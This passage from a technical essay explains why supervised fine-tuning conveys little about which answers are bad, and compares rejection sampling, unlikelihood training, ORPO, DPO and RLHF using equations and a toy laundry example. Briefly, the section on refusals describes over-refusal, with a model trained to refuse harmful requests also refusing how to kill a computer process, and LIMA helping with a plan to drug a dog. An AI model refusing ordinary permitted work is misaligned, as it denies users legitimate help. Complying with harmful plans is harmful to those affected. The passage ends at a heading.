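The logits of a real model can't move freely, because the same weights produce all of them. Ren and Sutherland express the effect of this in an equation. Let $x_u$ be the text on which the model takes a training step and $x_o$ some other text on which a researcher observes its predictions. For a small step, the change in the log-probabilities at $x_o$ is approximately

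$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; A(x_o)\; K(x_o, x_u)\; G(x_u, y_u)$$

$G$ is the gradient on the logits, with $y_u$ as the demonstrated token. $K$ measures how strongly a change at $x_u$ carries over to $x_o$, which depends on how much the model uses the same weights in the same way for both texts. $A$ converts the changed logits into changed log-probabilities that still describe a proper distribution, and none of the three terms includes a measure of the answer's quality.

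Ren and Sutherland first illustrate the equation with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Training it on a picture of a 4 also raises the probability it gives to "4" when it is shown a 9, because the two digits look alike. Advice to rinse a shirt in hot water resembles advice to rinse it in cold water even more closely, because the wording, the tone and most of the steps are the same.

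Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, tested how fine-tuning only on good answers affects the probability of bad ones. They used OPT-350M, an open model with 350 million weights, and HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic that pairs chosen and rejected chatbot responses. Although they trained the model only on the chosen responses, the probability it gave to the rejected ones rose too, and sometimes a rejected response became more probable than the chosen one.

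The loss has no penalty that depends on quality. It does push down the tokens that weren't demonstrated at every step, because the probabilities have to add up to 1, as happened with "cool" and "hot". Hong and colleagues are therefore wrong to attribute the problem to the absence of a penalty. They conclude that the loss gives "no direct penalty" to the other tokens because, in the formula for cross-entropy, the log-probability of the demonstrated token has a coefficient of 1 and every other token has a coefficient of 0.

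The rejected responses became more probable despite this push because it acts directly on few of their tokens. Suppose a rejected response begins like the demonstrated one and then diverges. Training on the demonstration directly lowers the probability of the first token that differs. The tokens after it follow text that isn't in the demonstration, so their probabilities change only through generalization from other text. In a response of 50 tokens, training may directly lower the probability of one token and indirectly affect dozens. Most of the indirect effects are upward, since a base model that is learning to sound like an assistant assigns more probability to all assistant-like text and less to text that doesn't resemble an assistant's reply at all.

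The experiment was a pilot study on one small model, but Ren and Sutherland have since tracked the same quantities in six larger models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with up to 2.8 billion weights. They trained each model on 5,000 chosen responses from either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses GPT-4 had judged. After every 25 updates, they measured the probability the model gave to several kinds of text as responses to 500 of the training prompts. The probability of the chosen responses rose throughout, while that of the rejected responses rose slightly and then gradually fell. The probability of random strings of words fell from the start, as expected for text with little in common with the demonstrations.

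They attribute the turn to updates shrinking as the model comes to fit the demonstrations. The updates then do less to raise the probability of similar text, and this effect is outweighed by the downward pressure on everything except the demonstrated responses. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives the same explanation, with different turning points for different types of response. Hong and colleagues may have seen only the first phase. In the second phase, good answers that were not in the dataset lost probability along with the bad ones. Even rephrasings of the *chosen* responses rose and then fell in probability, so the fall does not show that the model was learning to avoid bad answers.

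*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar effect in models that describe images. As the training loss fell quickly under standard SFT, the entropy of the model's predictions on 1,000 other images also dropped sharply. Low entropy means that the model puts most of its probability on very few continuations, so acceptable alternatives must lose probability too.

Answers can also count as similar for surprising reasons. Ren and Sutherland found that responses written by ChatGPT strongly influenced one another however much their meanings differed, presumably because they shared a style. Training on a polished right answer may therefore raise the probability of a polished wrong answer more than that of a clumsy right one. All these models are small by current standards, and it is not known how strong the effect is in a model a hundred times larger. Better models may separate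 hot from cold water more cleanly, but that separation would come from what they already represent and not from the SFT loss.

### Likelihood is a poor guide to preference

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained on chosen responses learn to rank them above rejected ones. They measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, including for prompts it hasn't seen. Fine-tuning models of up to 7 billion weights on the chosen responses did not significantly raise ranking accuracy. This didn't surprise the researchers, because the training had given the models no information about the relative quality of the two responses.

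They also measured models that other developers had released. The table compares two base models with assistants made from them, using the average log-probability per token to reduce the effect of answer length. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Training | HH-RLHF test pairs | AlpacaFarm pairs | Synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Base model | 52.1% | 53.0% | 93.6% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | SFT | 52.2% | 54.5% | 93.6% |
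| Tulu 2 | SFT | 51.8% | 53.2% | 94.3% |
| Tulu 2 DPO | SFT, then preference pairs | 51.4% | 53.4% | 94.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Base model | 52.9% | 53.2% | 93.5% |
| Zephyr SFT | SFT | 49.5% | 54.5% | 94.3% |
| Zephyr DPO | SFT, then preference pairs | 50.9% | 54.3% | 95.1% |

Each figure comes from at most 1,000 pairs, so differences of a point or two mean little. SFT hardly changes the scores in any column. The assistant can tell the responses apart only where the base model already could, as in the synthetic pairs. But the models trained on preference pairs do no better, so low ranking accuracy isn't specific to SFT. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality, and a model can write better answers without ranking other people's correctly.

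Length is one reason that a model can give a worse answer a higher probability than a better one. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user who has been asking about VPN services decides to look up some reviews. The chosen response is a long paragraph of advice on comparing services, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The Pythia model that Chen and colleagues used as their starting point for preference training gave the short reply about $10^{199}$ times the probability of the long one. Each further token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a long answer has a low probability however good it is.

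Held-out loss, the usual check on whether training has gone on too long, has a similar weakness. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs. The loss on held-out demonstrations was lowest after the first epoch, but further training raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings, so they chose the final version by reward-model score. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in LIMA when they had ChatGPT grade responses from different points in training. The grades rose along with the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange answers.

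A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that 60% of people write "cold" and 40% write "cool", and compare two models:

| | "cold" | "cool" | "hot" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| Overconfident model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

The overconfident model has a much higher loss because it gives almost no probability to an answer that many people write. But it recommends hot water only 1% of the time instead of 30%, so readers will prefer its answers. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves more generally that a lower SFT loss does not guarantee that people will prefer a model's answers more often, even when all the demonstrations are answers that people preferred.

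These results also support SFT, since in both InstructGPT and LIMA the additional training produced better answers than the held-out loss would suggest. They show that the loss does not reliably distinguish good models from bad ones, and that developers had to judge the models another way.

### A harmless slip and a grave one

A demonstration might answer a parent's question about a child's fever with the correct dose of a medicine, "5" millilitres. If the model gives "5" a probability of 0.90, the loss at that token is $-\log 0.90$, or 0.105. The loss is the same whether the remaining 0.10 is on "five", which is equally correct, or on "50", which would give one parent in ten a dangerous answer.

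This follows directly from the formula. The loss at each position contains only the probability of the demonstrated token, and the way the rest is divided makes no difference. The harm a model is likely to do depends on exactly that division. If $c_k$ is the cost of writing token $k$, the expected cost is

$$\sum_k p_k\, c_k$$

and there is no $c_k$ anywhere in the SFT loss. With many demonstrations of the same answer, some writers would put "five", and the average loss would then favour leaving some probability there. That is a fact about how often people write the word. A typing error that half of all writers make would get the same protection, and a sound answer that nobody happens to give would get none.

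A developer could multiply the loss on important tokens, such as doses, by a larger weight. This makes the model more likely to get the dose right, but it doesn't penalize "50" more than "five" unless somebody also specifies how bad each wrong answer is.

### Would more demonstrations be enough?

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best possible model would match the demonstrators exactly, so if they never gave an unacceptable answer, neither would the model. It also wouldn't need information about which bad answers are worse than others. The objection to relying on demonstrations for safety is therefore about training on realistic amounts of data.

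With real data, the absence of an answer is often poor evidence against it. If 1,000 people answered the question about the shirt and nobody mentioned hot water, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such people would recommend it. But most prompts in a dataset have only one answer. Hot water is missing from that answer, but so are cool water, soda water, salt and nearly everything else that works.

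Training on this loss also does little to remove the last few bad answers. If a model matches the demonstrators except that one response in a thousand is something they would never write, its average loss per response is only 0.001 above the minimum. The Amazon team reached a loss of 0.42 per token after one pass through its data, or 42 for a 100-token response, so an improvement of 0.001 would be indistinguishable from noise. Yet at one bad response in a thousand, an assistant that answers a million questions a day gives a thousand unacceptable answers daily.

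More data wouldn't resolve the experts' disagreement if both only ever recommend cold water. The model would give both of the other answers a probability of zero, and nothing in it would show which expert was right.

### Demonstrating refusals and warnings

A demonstration can also pair a dangerous request with a refusal. Since the refusal is the recommended response, the pair implies that complying would have been worse. *PsychoSafe* (2026) used this approach on a fairly large scale, fine-tuning a Qwen model with 27 billion weights on 7,019 demonstrations of psychologically informed refusals. Each refusal follows reasoning that another model wrote to fit it.

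This works up to a point, but the model has to generalise from the requests it has seen refused to the ones it hasn't, and it can err in both directions. LIMA's few examples left it too compliant. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) warns that a model trained only on refusals may instead reject everything. It proposes mixing in harmless questions, with answers taken from the model before training, so that the model can learn roughly where the boundary lies by contrasting the two kinds of prompt. Prompts close to the boundary remain difficult because of the carry-over described above. Training a model to refuse to explain how to kill a person also makes it more likely to refuse when someone asks how to kill a process on a computer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) analyses such excessive refusal by applying Ren and Sutherland's equation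 to the first token of the response.

Refusals also address a different problem from the one in the shirt example. They identify requests the model shouldn't fulfil. The model should answer a question about wine stains, and the unacceptable answers are specific pieces of bad advice among many good ones.

A demonstrator can address some mistakes by naming them in the example answer, as in "use cold water, because hot water can set the stain". A model trained on this sentence may learn something about hot water and apply it elsewhere. But the loss rewards writing the warning, and any effect on the model's advice in other answers depends on how well it generalises. The demonstrator also has to foresee the mistake, which is easy enough for hot water but much harder for the odd errors that language models make and people don't.

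### What the base model already knows

The demonstrations may not need to contain a ranking, because the base model may already have learned one from pretraining text, which includes plenty of warnings about hot water and stains. On this view, a few good examples show the model that it should give good advice, and it uses its existing knowledge to infer which answers are unacceptable. This fits well with the superficial alignment hypothesis.

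There is some evidence that base models represent the difference between chosen and rejected responses. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared the internal activity of several models as they processed both kinds. The two groups mostly overlapped, but their centres were clearly separated, even in models that had only been pretrained. The distance between the centres grew by up to 40% after SFT and preference training. The separation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

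The model may well contain knowledge of which answers are unacceptable, and this probably explains a good part of why SFT works so well. But a difference in average activity doesn't show that the model uses this knowledge, and the ranking accuracies above suggest that its output probabilities barely reflect it on hard pairs. LIMA helped with a plan to drug a neighbour's dog, although it presumably had enough knowledge of the world to recognise the plan as a bad idea.

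If the base model favors the first laundry expert's view, it does so because that view is more common on the web. A developer whose standards differ from those of the web, or who wants to settle a question on which web pages disagree, can't rely on the model to learn the intended standards from examples that fit either view.

### Choosing examples is a judgement too

The strongest counterargument is that someone has usually read several answers and kept the best one as the demonstration, so the alternatives have already been judged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a systematic version called rejection sampling, in which a reward model ranks a language model's own answers and supervised fine-tuning uses only the top-ranked ones.

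This can convey a surprising amount about bad answers. Suppose the model recommends cold, cool and hot water with its original probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. A judge sees a few of its answers at a time and keeps one. The judge considers cold and cool equally good, picks between them at random, and keeps hot only when there is nothing else. If the developer repeats this many times and trains on the results, the model moves toward these probabilities:

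| Training data | "cold" | "cool" | "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, unselected | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| The better of two answers | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| The best of four answers | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.01 |

"Cool" starts out 1.67 times as likely as "hot". The ratio rises to about 7 when the judge keeps the better of two answers, and to almost 90 with the best of four. The expert's single demonstration had lowered it. Selection works here because many of the sets contain no answer with "cold", so the judge has to choose between "cool" and "hot", and that choice affects what goes into the dataset. The second laundry expert would have kept the answers with "hot" and ended up with a different model.

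Zhang and Ranganath work out how much a model can gain from this. Let $h(x,y)$ be the probability that a judge prefers answer $y$ to another answer the original model gives to the same prompt $x$. After SFT on the better of two answers, the new model ideally beats the original in a share of comparisons equal to

$$0.5 + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_y\left[h(x,y)\right]$$

In the example, $h$ is 0.65 for cold and cool water and 0.15 for hot. The variance is 0.0525, so the new model would win 60.5% of comparisons. A model that never recommended hot water would win 65%. If the original model's answers are all equally good or all equally bad, the variance is zero and selection brings no improvement. Stricter selection can improve the model more, as the best-of-four row shows, but every discarded answer must still be generated and judged.

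In experiments with a Pythia model of 2.8 billion weights, SFT on preferred answers improved the model about as much as the theory predicts. The theory predicts a larger gain from RLHF, but the actual gain was well short of that because RLHF was harder to optimise. A method that uses less of the available information can therefore still be competitive in practice.

Curation can thus convey some judgement about bad answers through SFT, but only by changing which responses are in the dataset and how often they appear. If two people's standards would produce the same dataset, they produce the same model, even if one person considers an answer dangerous and the other considers it harmless. With one expert-written answer per prompt, this is true of any two people who favour the same answers. Selecting from many candidates distinguishes between far more people's standards, but the model still trains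 only on the selected answers, without information about which candidates were rejected or how much worse they were.

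## How can information about bad answers be added?

Some ways of using rejected answers keep the SFT loss and change only the data. Others add a term to the loss or replace the loss, and the most elaborate has the model write new answers for a reward model to score. The shirt example is a simple way to compare them. The model starts with probabilities of 0.20 for "cold", 0.50 for "cool" and 0.30 for "hot", so "cool" is 1.67 times as likely as "hot". One SFT step on "cold" cut that ratio to 1.36. If training uses the information that hot water is bad advice, the ratio should rise.

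### Keeping the best of several answers

The smallest change is rejection sampling, the method behind the best-of-two and best-of-four figures above. It requires prompts and a judge, which can be a person, a reward model or, for problems with a known solution, a program. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) adds that the developer has to sample with enough randomness for the answers to differ, and can keep the top few instead of only the best. The judge will repeatedly see answers that recommend hot water, because the model itself produces them.

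Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is a limited form of RL. Let the reward $R(y)$ be 1 if the judge keeps answer $y$ and 0 otherwise. RL tries to maximise $J(\theta)$, the average reward of the answers that the trained model $\pi_\theta$ gives. The answers in the dataset came from an earlier model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so each one needs a weight that corrects for the difference:

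$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,R(y)\right]$$

Any positive number $u$ is at least $1 + \log u$. Putting the ratio of probabilities in place of $u$ gives

$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[R(y)\log \pi_\theta(y)\right] + \text{constant}$$

Discarded answers have a reward of 0, so they contribute nothing. This leaves the SFT objective on the kept answers, multiplied by the share of answers the judge kept. SFT on curated answers therefore raises a lower bound on the RL objective.

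The bound equals the true rate of acceptable answers before training and loosens as the model changes. Suppose the judge accepts "cold" and "cool" as descriptions of water. Before training, 70% of the model's answers are acceptable, and the bound is 0.70. If the model matches the kept answers, with probability 0.29 on "cold" and 0.71 on "cool", all its answers are acceptable, but the bound is 0.95. If it instead puts 0.98 on "cold" and 0.01 on each of the others, 99% of its answers are acceptable, but the bound is −0.94 because the model rarely gives "cool", which is common in the data. SFT on the kept answers would move the model away from this distribution, even though it would score almost perfectly under RL.

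Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving more weight to kept answers that have become more likely since the data was collected. They limit the weights to keep the updates from becoming too noisy. On the same curated reasoning data, the weighted version beat ordinary SFT and reached 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for school students. If the judge gives grades, the same argument supports sampling answers in proportion to their grades.

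The argument doesn't hold for negative rewards, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. A curated dataset can leave out a bad answer but can't penalize the model for giving it. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), removing bad answers avoids the catastrophic failures that training against them can cause, but it also keeps the model close to the distribution the answers were sampled from, which limits progress until the developer samples new ones.

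### Labelling answers in the prompt

A developer can keep bad answers in the training data by labelling them. The developer adds a line to each prompt, such as "Give a good answer" or "Give a bad answer", depending on how the judge rated the response. The model then trains on all the examples with the ordinary SFT loss. When someone uses the trained model, the software automatically adds the "good" line to the prompt.

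This method needs each answer to be labelled good or bad, but it doesn't need pairs of answers. The labels show which answers are bad, which unlabelled demonstrations can't do. With unlimited data, though, the model would respond to the "good" line with "cold" 29% of the time and "cool" 71%, the same as if the developer had discarded the bad answers. Any advantage over discarding them has to come from generalisation, for example if the model learns what bad laundry advice has in common.

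Generalisation can also do harm here, because the two versions of the prompt differ by one word. A training step that makes "hot" more likely after the "bad" line will also make it more likely after the "good" line, unless the model has learned to treat the two lines very differently.

### Penalising marked text

Unlikelihood training adds a penalty to the SFT loss for text that somebody, or some program, has marked as bad. For a marked token with probability $p$, the penalty is

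$$-\log(1 - p)$$

The penalty is close to zero when the token is improbable and grows without limit as the token's probability $p$ approaches 1. Hong and colleagues describe an early use, in which the penalty stopped models from repeating themselves. The program marked recently used tokens, so nobody had to label anything.

In the shirt example, a unit step on the SFT loss for "cold" plus the penalty for "hot" gives probabilities of 0.47 for "cold", 0.37 for "cool" and 0.16 for "hot". "Cool" is now 2.28 times as likely as "hot". The SFT loss still pushes "cool" down, but the penalty on "hot" pushes it partly back up.

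Somebody has to know which text to mark as bad. This is easy when one word makes the advice bad. But when a whole response is only worse than another, marking all of it would also penalise wording that the good answers share, such as "rinse it from the back with".

### ORPO

Hong and colleagues avoid the marking problem by comparing whole responses. Their method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), trains on preference pairs. It adds a second term to the SFT loss on the chosen response $y_w$, which compares it with the rejected response $y_l$:

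$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1 - P(y)}$$

$P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the response, so a response doesn't score lower just because it is longer. The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the comparison. Hong and colleagues used $\lambda$ values from 0.1 to 0.25. ORPO needs no separate SFT stage and no second model in memory.

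With $\lambda$ at 0.25, a training step that prefers "cold" over "hot" gives probabilities of 0.53 for "cold", 0.30 for "cool" and 0.17 for "hot". "Cool" is then 1.72 times as likely as "hot", barely more than at the start. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the ratio falls to 1.50. The comparison helps, but ORPO still includes the full SFT loss, which lowers the probability of every answer that nobody demonstrated.

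The published results look better than this suggests. GPT-4 judged Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights, better than an older OpenAI model in 71.8% of comparisons after ORPO, and in 50.6% after SFT followed by DPO. But the baselines may have been weak. In the same study, Llama 2 after SFT, with or without DPO, produced output that the researchers couldn't evaluate, although other developers have trained good assistants from that model in the same way.

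### DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the SFT loss and trains only on the comparison between preferred and rejected answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it from the RLHF objective in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

The first part is the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x, y)$, and that people prefer one answer to another with probability

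$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

If people prefer cold to cool water 73% of the time, and cool to hot 73% of the time, each gap in score is one point, and the model predicts that they prefer cold to hot 88% of the time. It cannot represent a group whose preferences are circular. Since only differences between scores matter, no score separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Training a reward model means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over the labelled pairs.

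The second part is what RLHF does with the scores. It looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The KL divergence here takes the two models in the opposite order from the one in SFT. It penalises the new model most for giving answers that the old one would hardly ever give.

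This problem has an exact solution. Give each answer a weight $v(y)$, which is its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Writing out the KL divergence and combining the two terms turns the objective into

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log v(y)\big]$$

The weights aren't a probability distribution, because they don't add up to 1. Let $Z(x)$ be their sum over all responses. Dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution,

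$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is at its best, zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The ideal model thus takes each answer's original probability, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving for the score instead:

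$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, what remains of the formula gives each response an implicit score:

$$s_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

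The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with these scores in it:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a frozen copy of the starting model and pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. The language model serves as its own reward model, and an answer's reward depends on how much more likely the answer has become since training began. Each update pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with the same weight on both. This weight shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without it.

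Suppose a labeller has chosen "cold" over "hot" and nobody has judged "cool". With $\beta = 1$ and the starting model as the reference, both scores begin at zero, so the weight is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. A unit step adds 0.5 to the logit of "cold", subtracts 0.5 from the logit of "hot", and doesn't change the logit of "cool". The table compares this update with those from the other losses.

| One unit step on | "cold" | "cool" | "hot" | "cool" relative to "hot" |
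|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.67 |
| SFT | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 1.36 |
| SFT with unlikelihood penalty | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 2.28 |
| ORPO, $\lambda = 0.25$ | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 1.72 |
| DPO, $\beta = 1$ | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 2.75 |

The directions of the steps are comparable, but their sizes aren't strictly so, because a developer can multiply any of these losses by a constant. Under DPO the rejected answer falls by 12 points, while "cool" falls by about one, and only because the probabilities have to add up to 1. After ten DPO steps "cool" is 7.6 times as likely as "hot", compared with 1.12 times after ten SFT steps.

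DPO preserves "cool" only because it doesn't change answers that the pairs don't cover. If the starting model had tended to recommend bleach, and no pair mentioned bleach, DPO would have preserved that recommendation too.

### RLHF

RLHF goes after the same objective by a longer route, with a separate reward model and a stage of RL. For the final InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues maximised

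$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

The last term continues some ordinary pretraining on general text $z$, to limit the loss of older abilities.

The data consist of comparisons plus a supply of prompts that need no labels. A reward model that has learned from other comparisons about laundry might give cold water 1, cool water 0.8 and hot water −1, even if nobody ever ranked cool water for this prompt. The formula for $\pi^*$ then gives the ideal model for each value of $\beta$:

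| $\beta$ | "cold" | "cool" | "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The scores show that cool water is nearly as good as cold and that hot water is much worse. Neither a demonstration nor a single pair can show this. But when $\beta$ is small, even the slight preference for cold water becomes strong.

In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution when they use the same pairs. In practice, RL often does better, though it requires keeping several models in memory and generating text throughout training. Swamy et al. (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, tested several explanations for this and found the most support for the idea that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A fairly simple reward model can then be learned from the pairs, and RL has to search only among language models that are optimal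 under some simple reward model, whereas DPO searches a larger space with the same data.

### Does the extra information help?

The InstructGPT comparison persuaded many developers. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the SFT-only model of the same size 73.4% (±2 points) of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model hadn't simply learned the tastes of the contractors who produced its data.

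But besides using a different kind of signal, the InstructGPT model was trained with many more prompts and about 12 times as much fine-tuning compute. Some of the gap between the two models might have closed if OpenAI had put the same effort into more demonstrations.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, compared SFT and DPO on the same dataset. They took the preference dataset UltraFeedback and removed every response written by a model that ranked near or above Llama 3.2 3B in public voting. They then took two Llama 3 models that were already assistants, and trained one copy of each with SFT on the remaining chosen responses and another with DPO on the remaining pairs. The table gives the average score on eight benchmarks.

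| Further training | Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the same pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

The design puts SFT at a disadvantage, because imitating weaker models is likely to make a model weaker. DPO's gains are also small. But the chosen responses were generally worse than what the models could already write, so the improvement must have come from the contrast with the rejected responses.

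A second experiment supports this. Geng and colleagues had the 8B model write answers, paired them with answers from the 3B model, and trained the 8B model to prefer its own. Its average score rose to 64.3. The score fell to 63.2 when they instead reversed the labels, and to 62.7 when they used SFT on the model's own answers. The method also worked at full scale. With pairs of answers from two small Qwen models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion weights, they matched the scores of Tülu 3, whose developers had used much larger models to write responses and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements to rank them.

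In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), having stronger models write the chosen responses widened the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses on all five measured aspects of reasoning. The researchers attribute the gains on unfamiliar kinds of problem to this wider gap. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO update into the part that raises chosen responses and the part that lowers rejected ones. Early in training, the second part holds back the first, and the paper tentatively suggests that this helps DPO generalise better than SFT.

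The contrast between chosen and rejected responses shows which way to change the model's answers, but not how far. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues started with a model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer. They trained it on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average to 4.4, closer to the three in the examples, as expected from imitation. DPO raised it to 81.1, with almost every word a heading.

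### When the chosen answer falls too

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a different problem, which arose when the company trained a 340-billion-weight model with DPO. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell steadily while the gap between them grew, even when the chosen responses were good.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose both responses start with a log-probability of −100, and training takes the chosen one to −110 and the rejected one to −125. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20. It would have fallen by the same amount if the chosen response had risen to −85 and the rejected one had stayed at −100. In the first case, though, the model has become about 22,000 times less likely to write the answer the labeller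 liked.

NVIDIA's remedy was to add back some of the SFT loss on chosen responses that its reward model rated highly. The company also objected that DPO treats all rejected responses alike, even those only slightly worse than the chosen one, so the model unlearns good answers. It developed a variant called reward-aware preference optimisation, whose loss is lowest when the gap between the model's implicit scores for the two responses matches the gap between the reward model's scores. Training then makes a slightly worse response only a little less likely.

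DPO raised the model's IFEval score only from 61.4% to 61.7%, and three rounds of the variant then raised it to 79.9%. The variant also used more data and started from the DPO model, so comparing the two gains doesn't isolate the effect of the new loss.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a problem with DPO in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of its network. DPO initially made the model less accurate than it had been after SFT, though the same recipe did not reduce the accuracy of an ordinary network. The developers suspected the mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among the parts, which they had set up for the higher learning rates of earlier stages. When they switched it off, DPO improved the model's answers and preserved its reasoning.

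### Where the probability goes

If the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, other responses must become more likely. A training step that lowers the log-probability of one token reduces that token's logit and raises the logits of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the logit of the most probable of them rises the most. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

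Take four possible tokens with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01, and push down the last one with a unit step:

| | Favourite | Second | Third | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.140 | 0.010 |
| After | 0.692 | 0.203 | 0.102 | 0.002 |

The rejected token starts with almost no probability, yet the most likely token gains nine percentage points and the two other alternatives lose more than the rejected token does. An unlikelihood penalty would have changed almost nothing here, because its gradient shrinks with the rejected token's probability.

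This doesn't happen where the chosen response says "cold" and the rejected one says "hot", because the two responses share the same text up to there and their effects on other tokens cancel. But the rest of the rejected response follows "hot", which the chosen response doesn't contain. From there on, DPO's direct effect is only to make the rejected response's tokens less likely.

In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, every kind of response they tracked became less likely during DPO. Probability instead concentrated on the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, faster than that of the chosen responses had risen during SFT. Together, these tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and the researchers suggest that this concentration explains why some models start repeating phrases after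 preference training.

The effect is worst when the rejected answers were improbable to begin with, as they often are when other models or people wrote them (off-policy data). Answers written by the model being trained have more probability to lose. As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland also ran SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones would no longer be improbable. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one given ordinary SFT. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers in 69% of comparisons and Claude in 60%.

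### Errors in the scores and labels

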